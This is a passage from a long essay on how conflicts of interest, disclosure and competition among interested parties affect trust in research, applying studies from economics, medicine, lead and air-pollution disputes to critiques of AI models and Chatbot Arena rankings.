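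Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own speciality. Finance economists lowered their trust in a paper on a trading strategy by 15% when its author had received $1 million in consulting fees, while economists who study competition between firms lowered theirs by 36%. For a paper on supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness, finance economists lowered their trust by 39% and competition economists by 23%. Similarly, a machine-learning engineer might be too lenient with an AI laboratory's report and too harsh with a security vendor's reply. In the same survey, 78% of economists said their own past disclosures had been adequate, but only 2% said the same of economists in general.

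The fall in trust understates how much less a conflicted paper is worth to a reader. Someone who suspects that many papers have hidden conflicts will already trust every paper a little less, before learning about any particular author. Barrios and colleagues correct for this with a formula:

discount = *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*))

The fall in trust is *r*, and *λ* is the share of papers that readers expect to have a conflict. The researchers found a potential conflict in 39% of papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2019 to 2023. With a 28% fall in trust, the average in their abstract, the discount is 0.28 / (1 − 0.39 × 0.72), or about 39%, so a conflicted paper would be worth about 61% as much as an otherwise identical paper without a conflict.

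According to a ProMarket article, there is logic to this measure, but its assumptions need another look, and *λ* is one of the most important. The result is sensitive to *λ*. The same fall in trust would imply a discount of 30% if readers expected conflicts in 10% of papers, and 49% if they expected them in 60%.

Barrios and colleagues checked whether readers were too harsh by calculating how a perfectly rational reader would react to the central bank studies that Fabo and colleagues had collected. Such a reader would lower their trust by 16% on learning that the authors worked for a central bank. In the closest case in the survey, an economist who had been an expert witness for the US Department of Justice, trust fell by an average of 14.5%. The researchers took this as a sign that people adjust by about the right amount.

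The match is weaker than it looks. Barrios and colleagues describe the 14.5% as the result when the witness's pay was unspecified, but elsewhere they report a fall of 8% in that case and 21% when readers learned of a $400,000 fee. Those two figures average 14.5%. The calculation also counts the whole difference between central bankers and academics as bias, although part of it may have other causes.

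The percentages are partly the researchers' choice. People answered in words, and the researchers converted "somewhat" less trust into a 20% fall and "seriously" less into 50%. When they used the AI model GPT-4 Omni to do the conversion, the results were 50% and 75%. With those numbers, readers would seem to lower their trust too much. The survey is therefore better evidence about which conflicts worry readers most than about whether they lower their trust by the right amount.

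People may also react less in practice than in a survey. Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between papers with and without conflicts in two leading economics journals. They also cite a study in which a service that recommends research to family doctors was 7% to 16.5% less likely to pick a paper with disclosed industry ties.

### Advisers who exaggerate after disclosing

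In the experiments with doctors and economists, the study stayed the same whether or not readers knew about the interest. A real author knows that readers will see the disclosure and can write differently because of it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that this can leave readers worse off.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* reports an experiment in which students estimated the value of six jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail. Each of the 147 students was either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, received a written suggestion from an adviser, and earned more the closer they came to the true value.

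In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when it was too high, and only one of these groups disclosed that conflict to the estimators. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
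| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimators' earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisers' earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4. After the warning, estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than when the conflict was hidden, and that difference was not statistically significant. Their average estimate was very close to the true average only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. With disclosure, individual estimates were less accurate and the estimators earned less.

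Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate, which they call strategic exaggeration. An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they call moral licensing. They examined both further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

People tended to underestimate the value of the coin jars, so inflated advice was sometimes nearer the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Cain and colleagues therefore ran another study in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict $255,000.

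Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, later repeated the house-price study. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, lists her replication as successful because disclosure again made the advice more biased. But Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed the estimates made by people receiving the advice or made those estimates less accurate, and she says the original study found little either. When she combined the results of both studies, however, the people receiving advice earned less with disclosure. The evidence that disclosure can make advisers exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people they advise.

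### Why a warning may not be enough

One reason people adjust too little is anchoring, the tendency for a number already in mind to pull an estimate towards it. In an experiment described in Cain's dissertation, he and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the US population, then about 281 million. The students first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some also learned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer in that direction. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. With so few students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it gives little reason to think that a disclosure beside a striking figure cancels the figure's effect.

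Social pressure can make people follow advice they have just learned to distrust. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut. A man gave passengers a choice between $5 for completing a survey and a lottery that paid less than $5 on average. Without advice, 8% chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did. When he recommended it and added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, they trusted him less, but 42% chose it. Passengers said they didn't want to imply that he was biased, and they felt pressure not to cost him his bonus.

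The pressure is weaker when people can decide in private. In a similar experiment with dice, 88% of people followed bad advice while the adviser was there, but only 50% stuck with it when they could change their minds after the adviser had left. When a third party disclosed the conflict, 52% followed the advice, compared with 84% when the adviser disclosed it in person. Someone reading a company's blog alone should feel little of this pressure, though a customer meeting the company's salesperson in person might feel much more.

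Disclosure can also make an adviser seem more expert. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video in which an actor playing a surgeon explained the treatments for early prostate cancer. When he added that he was biased towards surgery because he was a surgeon, 74% of the men chose surgery, compared with 65% when he did not. The men also trusted his expertise more when he admitted the bias. A security company that explains what it sells could benefit in the same way, because disclosing its interest also shows readers that it knows the subject.

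### When disclosure makes advisers more careful

Sah also found conditions in which disclosure reduces bias. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), she argues that disclosing a conflict reminds advisers of what people in their position ought to do. Advisers become less biased if the norm is to put clients first, and more biased if it is to look after themselves. Coin-jar advisers had no professional norm to recall, but doctors do. A company blog has no settled norm, since some readers expect a careful test there and others expect advertising.

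Disclosure can also help if advisers are able to avoid the conflict altogether. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments with real money. In one, 97 advisers helped partners estimate the number of dots on a grid (Medical Xpress, 2014). Advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict had a reason to turn it down, so that they could truthfully say they had none. AISLE cannot avoid the conflict that comes from being a security company, but a critic like AISLE can refuse free credits from a competitor of the claimant, or let someone else choose the test.

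Other experiments suggest that disclosure works better when bad advice has consequences for the adviser. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found less bias when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised learned the true answers. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang also found less bias when the people being advised could punish bad advice. However, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse. They thought compulsory disclosure might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

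Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the experiments favourable to disclosure made dishonesty too easy to spot. Advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true answer, and many gave advice outside it, so feedback exposed them as liars. A doctor who sincerely but wrongly believes that a sponsor's drug is best cannot be exposed in this way. The objection is strong because most biased experts probably believe what they say. Cain was also defending his own earlier experiments. The article makes this clear, although its formal statement declares no conflicts of interest.

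### When the company's name reveals the interest

These experiments were about drugs, economics, surgery, houses and coins, so their percentages may not apply to tests of AI models. But they suggest how to read a critique whose author works for an obvious competitor.

A formal disclosure should not further lower the trust of readers who already know about an interest, because they should have allowed for it when they saw the company's name. In Barrios and colleagues' model, a reader who is certain that a paper has a conflict loses no more trust on reading the disclosure. But the name helps only readers who know what the company sells. Someone who has never heard of Semgrep can't tell from its name whether it would gain from showing that AI models are good or bad at finding flaws. That reader also needs to know which result would help the company's sales.

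Disclosure can also give readers information that a company's name doesn't. In the economists' survey, readers already knew that a company had supplied the data, but their trust still rose or fell sharply depending on whether the company could review the paper. This supports extending the American Economic Association's rule on review rights to outside evaluations of AI models. A security vendor could say whether it had run other tests and left them out.

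Authors with an obvious interest also have a reason to exaggerate, because sceptical readers will discount whatever they say. The title of Vidoc's article overstated its results and may be an example, but a marketing department might have chosen it without thinking about sceptics. A headline can also anchor readers' judgment of the results, which is one more reason to read the results first.

Outsiders can sometimes check an AI critique within a day or two, as Chase Brower did when he tried AISLE's test on repaired code. This is close to the quick, clear feedback that Cain and Banker considered unrealistic in medicine. It gives a critic good reason to be careful about scores but much less reason to be careful about the choice of test, because rerunning a test does not reveal why the critic chose it.

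## When argument between interested parties brings out the truth

A critic who picks a slanted test can expect an answer from the claimant, who knows the system well and loses money if people believe the criticism. If each side exposes the other's tricks, readers might learn the truth from two biased parties. Courts work on this principle, and according to Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in persuasion*, it also underlies American free-speech law and media ownership rules. Economists have worked out when it holds, while philosophers of science have built simulations in which readers end up believing something false.

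### Why sellers reveal what they can prove

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesperson who can prove how good a product is, and who may hide the evidence but can't fake it. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument about warranties the same year. Both concluded that even the seller of a mediocre product will reveal its quality if buyers assume the worst of anyone who keeps quiet.

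Suppose five companies sell AI models that score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a respected test. Each company knows its own score and can prove it for free. Buyers pay $1 for every point they expect. If all five companies stay silent, buyers expect the average score and pay $60, so the companies with 80 and 100 do better by publishing. The silent companies now average 40, so the one with 60 publishes as well. That leaves an average of 30, so the company with 40 publishes too. Only the company with 20 is still silent, and buyers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

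Disclosure stops early if proof is expensive. At $15 per proof, the company with 40 would keep $25 after publishing but would get $30 by staying silent alongside the worst company.

Disclosure also stops early if buyers can't tell whether a silent company has anything to hide. Suppose there are many companies at each score and half of them have never taken the test. A company that scored 40 can hide among the untested ones. Buyers expect a silent company to score about 51, so the company has no reason to reveal its lower score. AI companies can hide in the same way because nobody keeps a register of the tests they run.

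### What a trusting reader needs from competitors

Buyers also have to know what evidence to ask for. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace has the lowest lifetime cost, counting price and fuel. A buyer who doesn't think about repairs won't notice that the chart leaves them out.

A competing salesman might mention them. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition can protect a reader who isn't sceptical enough to protect himself. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed reader may not need competition at all, and that for other readers competition is not generally enough. It is enough if the following conditions hold:

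- All the parties know the relevant facts.
- They can prove those facts with evidence that nobody can fake.
- Whenever the reader is about to make a wrong decision, at least one party would prefer the decision he would make with all the evidence.

A wrong decision can't last under these conditions, because somebody gains by producing the missing evidence. But two companies can compete fiercely without meeting the last condition. Suppose a business is choosing between a restricted AI model, a flaw-finding system that runs on any model, and the conventional scanner it already has. The profits in this table are invented. Each AI company earns a little from the other's sale, because the system needs a model and the model needs software around it.

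| The business's decision | Profit for the model's maker | Profit for the system's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the restricted model | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Buy the flaw-finding system | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Keep the scanner | $0 | $0 |

If the restricted model is the best choice and the business is leaning towards the system, the model's maker gains $8,000 by proving it. The system's maker has the same incentive in the opposite case. But if the scanner is the best choice, both companies lose by proving it, so they could argue for months without either mentioning that the business needs neither of their products. The business would have to learn that from someone who sells scanners or has nothing to sell.

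### Why opposed advocates may search harder

So far we have assumed that the parties already have the evidence, but often someone has to spend time and money finding it. Dewatripont and Tirole argued in *Advocates* (1999) that it can cost less to motivate two opposed advocates than one neutral investigator when pay can depend only on the final decision.

Suppose a regulator can tighten the rules for an AI model, relax them or leave them alone. One search might find a reason to tighten them, and a separate search might find a reason to relax them. Each search costs $6,000 and has a 40% chance of success. If both succeed, the reasons cancel out and the rules stay as they are.

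The regulator offers a neutral investigator a bonus if the rules change. One search gives the investigator a 40% chance of the bonus, and two searches give a 48% chance. The second search adds only eight percentage points because, if both searches find something, the findings cancel out and the rules stay the same. The bonus therefore has to be $75,000 to make the second search worth its $6,000 cost, and the regulator pays $36,000 on average for $12,000 of work.

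Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates and pays each only if the rules change in that advocate's direction. Each has a 24% chance of winning after a search and no chance without one. A $25,000 bonus for winning covers each advocate's costs on average, so the regulator gets both searches for an average of $12,000. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, no bonus would persuade the neutral investigator to do both.

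A regulator who could check the work could remove the problem in this example by paying for each search. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that also reward the information provided, and still finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents. Neither result shows that neutral investigators are lazy in practice. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview thoroughly without a bonus for any particular answer, and its staff presumably care about being right. The theory is more useful for explaining why a company like AISLE would produce a test at its own expense within a day of a competitor's announcement.

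### When more competitors mean more information

A company that designs its own test can mislead even a careful buyer without hiding or faking anything. Suppose a buyer thinks an AI model has a 30% chance of being reliable and will buy it if that chance reaches 50%. The company designs a test that every reliable model passes, along with three in seven of the unreliable ones. Out of 100 such models, 30 reliable and 30 unreliable would pass. A pass therefore raises the chance of reliability to 50%, so the company makes a sale 60% of the time.

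A competitor who loses when a model is sold has a reason to run a harder test on any model that passes an easier one. Wu and Ye tested a similar arrangement in a laboratory experiment (*Competition in Persuasion*, 2021). People who had no opponent chose vague tests, much as the theory predicts. When two opponents revealed information publicly, one after the other, they revealed more in total than one person did alone.

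Adding competitors doesn't always help. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) showed that the effect depends on which tests each party can run. Roughly, if each party can add whatever is missing from what the others have revealed, without anyone else's help, competing parties will reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. But companies that all want the same conclusion might reveal very little whether they compete or collude. In the 2011 version of their paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica found that completely opposed interests lead to full revelation.

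The number of competitors matters more when each company discloses the quality of its own product. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), similar parties compete for one customer, and each reveals more as their number grows, until with infinitely many they would reveal everything. This is encouraging for buyers comparing many AI models, but it applies less to a dispute between one claimant and one critic.

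### Researchers whose bias never yields to evidence

All these arguments assume that each party responds to incentives and that readers draw sensible conclusions from what they see. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, Holman and Bruner simulated an otherwise honest group of researchers with one member who keeps producing results in favour of the wrong theory, whatever the others find. This one researcher prevented the group from ever settling on the truth.

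In simulations of this kind, researchers test only the theory they currently favour. Someone who loses faith in the better theory stops testing it and hears about it only from colleagues, including the biased one. Holman and Bruner explored two remedies, one of which lets researchers choose whom to trust. Hearing from many colleagues also helps, because researchers can then notice when one person's results differ from everyone else's. Large studies make a biased researcher easier to spot, since chance is a less plausible explanation for an odd result.

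A company doesn't need to employ such a person. It can find honest researchers whose usual methods happen to suit it and give them more money. In later work, Holman and Bruner called this "industrial selection" and gave the example of a class of heart drugs. Drug companies funded studies that measured irregular heartbeats, and these found that the drugs worked very well. Later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs were killing patients. An AI company could do something similar by giving free credits to testers whose favourite benchmark already makes its model look good.

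### Misleading readers with genuine results

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, showed that a company can mislead the public without influencing research at all. They took the idea from the tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It emphasised research that favoured the industry and questioned the rest. Their simulation works as follows:

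1. Researchers compare an old treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. They know only that the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse.
2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief in the new treatment. Those who think it is better test it a fixed number of times, while the others use the old one and learn nothing new.
3. Researchers share their results with some or all of their colleagues, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
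4. Policymakers, who start out doubtful, hear results from some of the researchers but run no tests.
5. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse.
6. The process repeats until the researchers agree.

Across many settings in the simulation, the researchers became almost certain that the new treatment was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse, even though nobody faked anything or did bad research.

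Suppose, for example, that the new treatment works 60% of the time, but everyone knows only that the rate is either 60% or 40%. Each success then multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Ten researchers try it on five patients each. One has five successes, two have four, four have three, two have two and one has one, which makes 30 successes among 50 patients. Three of the ten studies have more failures than successes, so they are evidence for the wrong rate. A policymaker starts out 25% sure that the new treatment is better.

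| What the policymaker hears | Successes minus failures | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | 30 − 20 = 10 | 95% |
| Two studies with three successes each | 6 − 4 = 2 | 43% |
| Those two, plus the propagandist's three | 11 − 14 = −3 | 9% |
| All ten, plus the propagandist's three again | 35 − 30 = 5 | 72% |

If the next round goes the same way, the confidence of the policymaker who hears two researchers and the propagandist drops to 3%. A researcher who started at 50% and saw all ten studies in both rounds would be more than 99.9% sure of the truth. The last row counts three studies twice, which the simulation allows because people often hear the same result from several sources. Weatherall and colleagues also ran a version without double counting, in which the propagandist had less influence but could still mislead people.

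Small studies greatly help the propagandist. If the researchers in this example pooled their 50 patients into two studies of 25, the chance that a study pointed the wrong way would fall from 32% to 15%, and the propagandist could expect about 0.3 misleading studies per round instead of three. Adding researchers doesn't necessarily help the policymaker, who gets no extra evidence directly if they still listen to only two, while the propagandist has more studies to choose from.

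A propagandist can also run new studies and publish only the favourable ones, which works best when each study is as small as possible. To discredit a treatment that works 55% of the time, a propagandist with 1,000 patients could treat each patient as a separate study and publish only the 450 or so failures. But Weatherall and colleagues found that sharing other people's results was often more effective, especially when many researchers were working on a difficult problem. It is also cheaper, and readers can't dismiss the research as the company's own.

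The policymakers in this simulation are much more trusting than Milgrom's buyers, and never suspect that somebody chose which studies to show them. They also hear from only one partisan. Suppose a second partisan passes on only the seven favourable studies from the example. Although both partisans are still biased, a policymaker who listens only to the two of them hears all ten studies once and ends up 95% sure of the truth.

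### Five conditions, applied to AI

The hopeful theories and the gloomy ones therefore disagree less about people than about the circumstances in which they argue.

| Condition | When argument helps | When argument misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable evidence | Parties can hide evidence but not fake it | Readers can't check the results or how somebody selected them |
| Equal access | Every party can obtain the same evidence | One party controls the evidence |
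| Opposed interests | Somebody gains by correcting any mistake | All the parties want the same conclusion |
| Affordable tests | Critics can afford large, repeated tests | Critics can afford only small tests, or none |
| A reader who hears both | The reader sees each side's evidence | The reader sees one side's selection and suspects nothing |

**Verifiable evidence.** The evidence in some AI disputes is easy to check. Anyone can download an open-weight model and rerun a critic's published prompts. But nobody outside Google can check the results on its secret chip designs, and only Iterate.ai can check the answers to its secret questions. Competition may make statements less reliable when readers can't verify them. *Trust me* (2022) reports an experiment in which sellers could lie about the quality of their products. Sellers with poor products lied more when they had competitors, even those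 who strongly disliked lying. Buyers didn't become suspicious enough, and both buyers and sellers did worse than without competition.

Readers may also lose the chance to check a result, because nobody outside the company can repeat a test of a closed model once the developer withdraws it.

Critics may lack equal access to a system because the claimant often decides who may test it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, so several of its critics had to test other models. Software licences have also kept comparisons of chip-design tools private. A critic without access can't add the missing evidence, so Gentzkow and Kamenica's guarantee doesn't apply.

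A claimant that invites testers chooses who they are and perhaps what they may examine. This is not always bad for readers. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018) describes an experiment in which one person made a two-part statement and a listener could check only one part. When the speaker chose which part, listeners were more likely to see the speaker's best evidence, and they earned about as much as when they chose for themselves. But those listeners could always check something, while an outsider who can't use a closed model may not be able to check anything.

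AI companies have opposing interests in whose product people buy, but nearly all of them gain if people think AI is powerful and worth paying for. In the Mythos dispute, most of the companies had strong reasons to correct each other about which model or scaffold mattered, but much less reason to ask whether a customer needed AI at all. The least flattering result came from curl's Daniel Stenberg, who wasn't selling a competing product.

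Interests are more clearly opposed when a company that sells filters criticises a model's safeguards. But interests can change, as Nvidia's did when it invested in Anthropic. Anyone relying on competitors to expose each other's mistakes should check whether one has since become the other's investor, supplier or customer.

A weak result may go uncorrected when few critics can afford to repeat the test behind it. Cisco's attack on DeepSeek's R1 cost less than $50, so almost any critic could afford a similar test. Far fewer could afford to repeat Anthropic's $20,000 search of OpenBSD or the San Diego group's training of AlphaChip.

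Cheap tests let more critics take part, but if each critic runs a model only three or eight times, there will be plenty of flukes for a partisan to share. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that researchers combine small studies before publishing them. AI critics could do this by agreeing on a set-up, running it separately and publishing all the runs together. Vidoc and Semgrep, for example, could each have run the other's FreeBSD test and pooled the scores for each set-up.

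**The reader hears both sides.** Companies can meet the other four conditions and still leave readers misinformed, because many people see only the first headline. Google's full rebuttal to the 2023 San Diego study appeared 20 months later, and anyone who read just one of them got only one side's account of the missing pre-training.

News reports that give both sides equal space only partly solve the problem. In another version of their simulation, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a "fair" journalist, who reported one study on each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but never faster than when the journalist picked two studies at random, and often much more slowly. In the ten-study example, an average pair of opposing studies raises the policymaker's belief from 25% to about 29%, compared with 43% for two typical studies and 95% for all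 ten. A journalist covering a dispute about an AI model would help readers more by reporting how many tests there were and how they came out than by quoting one company on each side.

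## What happened when interested critics challenged a finding

Unlike the policymakers in those simulations, someone in a real dispute sometimes sees the original records. Psychologists with ties to the lead industry challenged a famous study of lead, manufacturers challenged a study of air pollution, and employees of an AI company challenged a popular ranking of chatbots. How much readers learned from each challenge depended largely on who got to examine the data.

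### Lead and children's intelligence

In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published a study of lead in the milk teeth of schoolchildren from two towns near Boston. The 58 children with the most lead scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test than the 100 with the least, though none had obvious symptoms of lead poisoning. According to Education Week (1994), the study increased public concern and led to stricter federal limits on children's exposure.

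Stricter limits were expensive for companies that sold lead for petrol, paint and other products. About six months after the study appeared, the industry's research organisation began asking for Needleman's raw data. He refused because he thought its technicians would distort the data, though he shared them with other scientists.

One of Needleman's main critics was Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who had published her own research on lead and received money from the same industry organisation. In 1983 a panel advising the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found faults in both researchers' work and thought neither had settled the question. Needleman supplied further analyses, and the EPA then accepted his result.

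The dispute started again in 1990, when the government sued several companies over contaminated land in Utah. Needleman was an expert witness for the government, and Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, were experts for the companies. Ernhart and Scarr spent two days examining his records, and in 1991 they accused him of scientific misconduct. They suspected that he had chosen which children to leave out, and which other influences on IQ to adjust for, in ways that gave him the result he wanted.

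Needleman's employer, the University of Pittsburgh, investigated first. After he sued, the university broke with its usual policy and agreed to hold open hearings, as Education Week (1992) reported. The federal Office of Research Integrity finished its own three-year investigation in 1994 and found errors in the published accounts of his work but no misconduct.

Two publications reported this outcome very differently. LEAD Action News' *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994) printed a campaign group's summary, which gave the central finding as "No Scientific Misconduct." Education Week opened its report by saying that Needleman had misrepresented his work in several articles, and gave the verdict two paragraphs later. Anyone who read only the top of either article would have missed half of the result.

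The confirmed errors were largely in how Needleman's papers described his procedures, and he published a correction. The more important question was whether leaving children out had created the difference in IQ. Hugh Pitcher, who had worked at the EPA, said the researchers excluded children for reasons such as a head injury, and did so before they knew anyone's IQ. *lead lies and data tape*, a news article about the case, concluded that any lapses did not change the outcome. Ernhart replied that Needleman should still have done things properly, which was a fair complaint about his methods but not evidence that lead was any safer.

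By then the EPA had stopped using the study, because newer research had found effects at even lower levels of lead. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled the records of 1,333 children whom seven studies had followed over time. They estimated that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about seven IQ points, and that most of the loss came at the low end of that range.

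Ernhart and Scarr therefore found real errors in a study whose main conclusion was correct. The first round of criticism probably improved the evidence, since it led Needleman to do more analysis and the EPA to examine his data closely. The misconduct case added much less to what was known about lead. It took three years to establish whether Needleman had been dishonest, and he told Goodman, in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, that he had "no original ideas" while the case was pending.

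### The Six Cities air pollution study

Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate in the most polluted city was 1.26 times the rate in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking, weight and other differences. Deaths were particularly closely linked to PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. Two years later, a study of American Cancer Society volunteers in 151 areas reported a ratio of 1.17. In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on these particles.

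The EPA's limits on fine particulate matter affected power stations, factories, refineries and vehicle makers. A think tank that campaigns against regulation published a critique of them, *The EPAs Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards Lung Disease and Mortality* (Arnett, 2010). Arnett wrote that the EPA had expected the limits to prevent 20,000 deaths a year at a cost of $6.3 billion. He put the cost at $70 billion or more a year, claimed the limits had no health benefit, and called the link between particles and death weak.

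The association was weak in the statistical sense. If 10 people in every 1,000 would normally die in a year, a ratio of 1.26 means between two and three extra deaths. Some other difference between the cities could produce a gap of that size, and the researchers had only six cities, and so six levels of pollution, to compare. But everybody breathes the air, so two or three extra deaths per 1,000 people would add up to a very large number across a country.

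Industry groups asked for the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, and critics took the refusal as a sign that Harvard had something to hide. In 1997 Harvard agreed to let the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation, arrange an independent reanalysis of both studies.

#### How the institute kept its funders apart from the answer

The government and the car industry had set up the institute in 1980 because neither believed the other's research on exhaust fumes. The EPA pays about half of its core budget, and vehicle and engine makers pay about half. The money goes to the institute as a whole, so a company can't choose which studies to fund.

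A board with no ties to either funder runs the institute. One committee of scientists chooses the research, and a second committee that had no part in choosing it reviews the results. The institute publishes its findings whether or not they suit a funder, and it doesn't recommend policies. Both funders can suggest topics, but neither can pick the researchers or stop a report.

The reanalysis had some further safeguards:

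1. A panel of outside experts chose the team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
2. The team worked with the original records, under an agreement that protected the participants' privacy.
3. It first checked the records and tried to obtain the published numbers again. Then it tested whether other reasonable methods gave a different answer.
4. A review panel published its own commentary beside the team's report, so readers did not have to rely on the team's reading of its results.

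Joint funding works here because the two funders want opposite things. Manufacturers could have dismissed a result that supported the limits if the EPA had paid for everything, and environmental groups could have dismissed a result that didn't support them if the manufacturers had paid. A company that disliked one report could stop contributing, but it would have no part in the next one and would still face the same regulator. The theory of competing advocates recommends a similar arrangement, except that here the funders' opposing interests protect a neutral investigator instead of producing two partisan ones.

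The arrangement was incomplete because the owners of coal-fired power stations also had a stake in the particle limits but did not have the carmakers' place among the institute's regular funders. The separation between money and decisions is much better evidence of the institute's independence than its description of itself as "independent and unbiased".

#### What the reanalysis found

Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) came out in July 2000. Krewski's team obtained almost the same numbers as the original researchers:

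| Death rate in the most polluted area compared with the least | Original study | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The team found a programming mistake that had cut short some people's follow-up in the Six Cities data, removing about 1% of the total observation time. Correcting it hardly changed the result.

The second part of the reanalysis, which the Health Effects Institute describes as tests against alternative risk models, was more informative. The link between particles and death largely held up, but it was weaker among people with more education. Sulphur dioxide, a gas that often comes from the same chimneys, was also associated with deaths, so particles might not be responsible for all the deaths attributed to them. Neither the Harvard researchers nor their critics had established this. The reanalysis also needed corrections,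 which later copies include on a sheet dated November 2001.

It took about three years and did not end the argument. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule 2012) lists the objections that remained. One critic, Suresh Moolgavkar, had argued that the standard statistical model might not control properly for other influences and that risk might not rise in a straight line with pollution. There were also few observations at or below current pollution limits.

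Researchers answered much of this with more data. A follow-up of the Six Cities participants, lasting up to 35 years, found a 14% higher death rate for each extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre. The 1993 result is about 13% on the same scale, since the most and least polluted cities differed by 18.6 micrograms and 1.26 to the power of 10/18.6 is 1.13. In 2017 another Harvard group examined the records of about 60 million older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports that the group found higher death rates even where the air met national standards.

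Those researchers were from the same university as the original team, so they were less independent than Krewski, but they used a public dataset that other scientists could obtain. They chose it partly in response to the old complaint about "secret science," which Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, had revived. The evidence was clearly better after the challenge. Manufacturers had a selfish reason to demand the data, but their demand led to one of the most thorough checks any environmental study has had.

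### The Leaderboard Illusion

On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, people type a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings. A model that leads another by *d* points is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, or about 64% for a 100-point lead. AI companies advertise high scores, and buyers notice them.

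In April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the ranking favoured a few large companies. Several of the authors worked at Cohere, which sells language models in competition with Google, OpenAI and Meta, and others were at universities including Stanford and Princeton. They examined about two million contests and made four main criticisms:

| Practice | What they reported |
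|---|---|
| Private testing | Meta tried 27 unreleased versions before it launched Llama 4 |
| Unequal data | OpenAI received about 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% |
| Training on the data | Adding it to a small model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% |
| Quiet removals | LMArena had effectively retired 205 models but listed only 47 as retired |

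Private testing matters because it lets a company publish only its best score. If 27 versions of a model are equally good and luck typically moves each score by 10 points, the top-scoring one will appear about 20 points better than it really is. Cohere also showed the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of one of its own models, whose scores ended up 17 points apart.

LMArena replied that it had explained its policy on private testing more than a year earlier, and that any company could enter as many models as it liked. It added that a model keeps collecting votes after its release, so a lucky start wears off. This is a good answer to the example above, where the versions are equally good, but a weaker one when they really differ. A company with 27 attempts can find the version that voters like best, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage. Choosing models this way could lead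 companies to enter specially tuned versions, as Meta did with Llama 4.

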